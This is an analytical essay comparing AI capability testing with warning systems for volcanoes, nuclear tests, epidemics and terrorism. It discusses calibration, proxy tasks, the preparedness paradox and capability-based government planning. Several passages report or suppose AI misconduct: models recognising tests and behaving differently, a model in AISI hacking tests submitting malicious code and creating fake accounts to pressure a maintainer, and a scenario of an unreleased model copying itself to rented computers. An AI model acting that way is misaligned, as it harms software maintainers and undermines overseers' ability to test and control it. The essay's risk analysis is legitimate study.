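Testing AI differs from watching a volcano in the kind of hazard involved, as well as in the limited access to evidence. Eruptions are natural hazards, and nuclear tests are human-made. Epidemics are usually a mixture, because the virus comes from nature but spreads through what people do. AI systems are entirely human-made, which may weaken the comparison with older warning systems.

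The US Department of Homeland Security prepares for both hurricanes and terrorist attacks. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged only the department's methods for analysing the risk of natural disasters adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether its other methods were valid and reliable. Analysts of natural hazards usually have long historical records and some understanding of the physics. The rarest kinds of terrorist attack have almost no historical record, and terrorists change their plans when they see new defences.

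### Hazards that react to being watched

A volcano behaves the same way whether or not scientists are monitoring it, though they may misread the evidence, as they did with the ash on Guadeloupe.

Epidemics do change, because people who hear a forecast may stay at home. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, studied this with a standard model that divides the population into susceptible, infected and removed people (those who have recovered or died). Let α be the rate at which contacts spread the infection and β the rate at which infected people recover or die. The largest share of the population infected at once is then

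I* = 1 − β/α − (β/α) ln(α/β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the values in their simulations, the forecast peak is 67%. If the forecast frightens people into halving their contacts from the start, α falls to 0.5 and the peak falls to 48%. The original forecast then looks much too high, although it was correct for how people were behaving when the forecaster made it.

In the simulations, people changed their behaviour gradually. When they responded quickly to the current number of infections, the peak fell by about 8%, and when they responded to a forecast, it fell by about 12%. An exaggerated forecast lowered the peak further, while an underestimate raised it. These results come from one simple model, not a real outbreak, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Record and Pershing ask whether a forecaster should ever prefer a frightening forecast to an accurate one, but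 also note that trust grows or erodes over a series of forecasts. The prefect of Guadeloupe's "1 in 10,000" shows how an overstated danger can look afterwards.

Forecasters can partly allow for such reactions. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compares models of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and concludes that predicting changes in people's behaviour improved accuracy more than any other feature it examined.

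A state that tests nuclear weapons can try to hide a test, for example by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves. AI developers resemble such a state more than they resemble a volcano or a virus, because they control the hazard and have a stake in the result. They also run many of the tests themselves, whereas other states do not rely on a state suspected of a nuclear test to analyse the IMS recordings for them. AI models can sometimes recognise a test, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December, and may then behave differently.

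Unlike a seismometer, an AI test can also do damage. During AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its work. These precautions were necessary, but they also limit early warning, because a paused test produces no evidence and testing a model with less internet access may reveal less about what an attacker could do with that model.

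The people who would misuse AI also react, and terrorism is a better guide to this than any of the three older fields. Analysts often estimate the risk of terrorism by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. The National Research Council warns that this can mislead when attackers choose their targets, because strengthening one target makes an attack on another more likely. Suppose that half of all attackers use a closed AI model and half use an open-weight one, and that 40% of attacks succeed with either. New safeguards then cut the success rate with the closed model to 10%. If nobody switches models, the overall success rate falls to 25%, but if everyone moves to the open-weight model, it stays at 40%. Some attackers may instead give up, and an analyst who ignores them will underestimate how much the safeguards help.

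### Calibration without catastrophes

Volcanologists and seismologists can check their methods against many past events. NCEI, a US government archive of environmental data, lists more than 800 significant eruptions. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, published by the Arms Control Association, counts 2,056 nuclear tests, of which the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 1,745.

Winson and colleagues could calculate how often volcano observatories had raised adequate alerts because they had 194 eruptions to count. No such rate can be calculated for AI tests, because AI has not yet caused or enabled a catastrophe on the scale the tests are meant to predict. AISI's July incident was at most a near miss, which is useful for improving test security but not for estimating how often tests would give warning of a disaster.

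The lack of a disaster so far is also less reassuring than it may seem. Suppose developers had released 100 advanced models without a catastrophe. Even if each release had carried a 3% risk, there would have been about a 5% chance of that outcome (0.97^100). The record would therefore not rule out a risk of nearly 3% per release, which is very high for an event that could kill tens of thousands of people. Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, so past releases are only a rough guide to the risk of new ones.

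The older fields have gaps in their records too. Nearly 40% of the volcanoes in one global catalogue have no dated eruption in roughly the last 12,000 years, but volcanologists can use evidence from similar volcanoes, as INGEOMINAS did at Ruiz. Severe pandemics are a closer match to AI because there have been few of them and each virus was different. In 1976 American officials were reasoning largely from one case, the 1918 pandemic, whereas AI testers have no comparable case to reason from.

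AI researchers don't agree on what an AI catastrophe would look like. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with climate science, where researchers can measure and statistically model quantities such as sea level and extinction rates. Nobody can say with much confidence what an AI-assisted biological weapon would be or how an attacker would use it, and the number of deaths would depend on both.

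In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, concluded that nobody can validate "predictive models of rare events that have not occurred". It recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that people can define and test. Seismologists did this when they set off chemical explosives in Nevada to study decoupling. AI testers can do the same by measuring whether a model helps novices with one laboratory procedure or can break into one kind of network. These tests can't measure how the parts would combine in a real attack, or whether anyone would attempt one.

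### From a signal to a danger

Seismologists use a formula to estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. The estimate is sometimes several times too high or too low, but the formula describes a physical relationship, and seismologists have fitted it to explosions of known size. Volcanologists' measurements are less closely related to the size of an eruption. At Pinatubo, volcanologists could not determine from gas readings how large an eruption to expect.

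AI testers have to infer a model's abilities from its score on proxy tasks, then infer from those abilities what harm it could cause. Barnett and Thiergart explain why even the first step is uncertain. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of hacking questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set. But a real attack isn't a sample from that set, so the score doesn't predict well how the attack would go. A model that can almost do each part of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from a user's instructions or examples.

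These errors multiply. If the estimates of ability, of the chance that someone uses it and of the size of the harm could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of expected harm could be wrong by a factor of 27.

Test scores set only a lower bound on a model's ability, so testers also need to know how hard they have tried to draw out that ability compared with how hard an attacker would try. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into this elicitation and that its assessments should therefore be cautious. But Stelling and colleagues found that the company does not justify its belief that its own elicitation is thorough enough.

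Volcanologists also have some physical grounds for expecting warning signs before an eruption, because magma has to rise first, and its rise often causes earthquakes or releases gas. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a developer who treats the absence of early signs as permission to build a more capable model assumes both that a measurable precursor exists and that testers will find it before the dangerous ability appears. No known law guarantees either. Phreatic eruptions such as Ontake are a better comparison here, because they too can come with almost no precursors.

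In its use of proxies, AI testing most resembles disease surveillance, where Google Flu Trends went wrong because its proxy drifted. But the gap between proxy and danger varies between AI abilities. The Firefox attacks that Lee obtained from GLM-5.3 worked against real software, so they are much closer to direct evidence of danger than a written plan for a biological weapon, which someone would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

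### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

People can move away from a volcano, but they can't stop it from erupting. An AI developer can withhold a dangerous model, restrict who uses it, or train a different one. This is the largest advantage AI testing has over volcano monitoring, because the developer can respond to a warning by removing the hazard, and nobody has to predict the date of the disaster.

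The advantage lasts only while the developer controls the model. Once its weights are public, everyone else can only prepare, like the residents of Armero. Withholding a model from sale may also be too late if the danger comes from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart note that a company could lose control of a system during training or internal use, before deciding whether to release it. Similarly, isolating a few patients can stop an epidemic early on, but not once the disease is widespread.

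When people respond to a warning by removing the hazard, they also remove the evidence that the warning was right. The evacuation at Pinatubo had no effect on the eruption, so everyone could see that the warning had been right. Suppose instead that a developer restricts 20 models after warnings that each might enable an attack, and that 10 of them would have done so if left unrestricted. If the restrictions prevent nine of those 10 attacks, harm follows only one of the 20 warnings. Someone who compared warnings with outcomes would call 95% of the warnings false alarms, although 10 of the 20 were right.

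A disaster can seem never to have been serious because people prepared for it well. People often call this the *prevention paradox*, but *preparedness paradox* is more exact. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the first term in 1981 for the fact that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them.

Record and Pershing recall that Britain and the United States took major national action against COVID-19 only after Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. The epidemic then departed from the projections. Harvard professor Vikram Patel later blamed early models for fuelling panic with "estimates of mountains of dead bodies". *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* replies that the high figures described what would happen if nobody intervened. This is fair, but it also shows that modellers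 need to state that condition prominently. *Performative paternalism* describes the same problem in forecasts of hospital bed shortages, which can persuade people to keep their distance and so reduce the number of beds needed.

Anyone who raised a false alarm can also use the paradox as an excuse and claim to have prevented a disaster. One way to check such a claim is to look at people the precaution did not protect. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in 1976, which left about 170 million unvaccinated. The virus did not spread among them either, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no pandemic.

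AI researchers could make a similar comparison using open-weight models that have the same abilities as a restricted model but none of its safeguards. If people caused no harm with such a model, the case for the restrictions would be weaker. The comparison is imperfect, like Lambert's, because the open model arrives after defenders have had time to prepare. Developers could also publish how many serious attempts at misuse their safeguards have blocked. That would at least show whether anyone had tried, though not whether they could have succeeded.

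### How far the two kinds of hazard overlap

One reply is that no disaster is purely natural. The lahar at Ruiz killed so many people because a town stood on the deposits of earlier lahars. The National Research Council gives a more complicated example from California, where farmers in the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers built about 1,800 kilometres of levees and channels, mostly in the nineteenth century. An earthquake could breach the levees and let in salt water from San Francisco Bay. The aqueduct that carries 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water starts in the delta and might then have to close for nine months. Nothing like this has happened before, so analysts lack adequate data, and the council considers the problem much like assessing the risk of terrorism.

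This is a good reply on calibration, because it shows that a natural hazard can also lack precedents. It is a weaker answer to the point about hazards that react. The state of the levees affects how much damage an earthquake does but not whether it happens, and nobody can hide an earthquake to protect a business.

An epidemic can also start in a laboratory. The institution that held the pathogen would then probably have the first evidence, and it might fear blame, lawsuits and lost funding. A laboratory outbreak is therefore a closer analogy to an AI developer's position than a natural outbreak is. The resemblance ends once people are infected, because outside scientists can get their own samples from patients in other countries, whereas a model can stay inside one company.

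A third reply is that many warnings fail for reasons that have little to do with the hazard. At Ruiz in January 1986, warnings had to pass through too many officials, and a warning about an AI system could be held up in the same way. This reply seems right, and it is the strongest reason to study the older fields. But organisational lessons also depend on what people want. A shorter chain of command helps officials who want to warn the public, but it does little when a company would rather not warn them.

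### Preparing without a forecast

Scientists can estimate how often earthquakes strike a region, but they have found no signal that predicts when and where the next one will come. Governments have therefore concentrated on reducing the damage and helping people recover. Mengesha and colleagues argue for a similar approach to AI, called *capability-based planning*. Here "capability" means what a government can do in a crisis, not what an AI system can do.

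Their main objection is to "predict-then-act" planning, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The British government's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it considers less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Either limit could easily exclude a new kind of AI disaster.

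The alternative starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and hacking. For each class, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This is meant to produce varied scenarios, whether or not they are likely. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Planners can then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

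They next rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would help and what side effects it would have. A government can then pick a rule for choosing among the capabilities:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
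|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps, without serious side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without serious side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | Helps and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human survival |

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. The exception was "decisive only", under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. Governments could improvise few of the capabilities once a crisis had begun. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a government missing one of those 12 might fail even if it had all the others.

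These results are only illustrative. The full table would have 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, but the researchers covered only 13 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did the rating themselves. They say the ranking is tentative.

The method also doesn't avoid prediction entirely. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios determines how much weight each hazard gets, as probabilities otherwise would. Mengesha and colleagues mention an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. In such a library, a capability useful only against terrorism could score up to 80%, however rare terrorism was. Deliberately varying the scenarios reduces this bias, but someone still has to decide which kinds of variety matter.

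A more important limit is that the method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when to pay for the parts that can wait. The researchers acknowledge this and want governments to revise the library when agreed warning signs appear, but someone would still have to watch for those signs. Response is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is fast or irreversible, as the spread of an engineered virus might be.

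The cost-loss rule can help separate precautions worth taking now from those that should depend on a warning. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance. This would also provide an authority able to act on what AI developers report, which the new reporting laws in California, New York and Europe now largely presuppose. If naming the agency costs $100,000 and would avoid a loss of $10 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 in 100,000, so there is little point in arguing over forecasts first. If halting the development of a model costs $1 billion and would avoid the same loss, the chance must be above 10%, and the decision depends on evidence that only a test or some other warning can supply.
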